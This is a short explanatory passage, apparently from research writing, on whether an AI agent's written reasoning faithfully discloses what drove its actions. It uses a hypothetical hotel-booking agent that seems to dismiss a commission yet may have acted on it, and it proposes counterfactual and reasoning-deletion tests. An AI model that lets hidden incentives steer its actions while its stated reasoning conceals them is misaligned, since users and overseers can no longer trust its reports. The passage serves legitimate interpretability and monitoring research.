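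The commission may have influenced the booking despite the apparent dismissal, or the agent may have chosen the hotel simply because it was closest to the conference centre. Under a test that only looked for a mention of the commission, this text would count as disclosing the agent's reasons, but it would not meet the stricter standard that Gema and colleagues used, because it never stated a decision to act on the commission.

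To investigate, developers could run the agent many times with and without the commission in its search results. If the agent booked that hotel much less often when the commission was left out, the commission had probably mattered. They could also delete the passage from the reasoning and let the agent continue from there, to see whether the written thought affected the booking.
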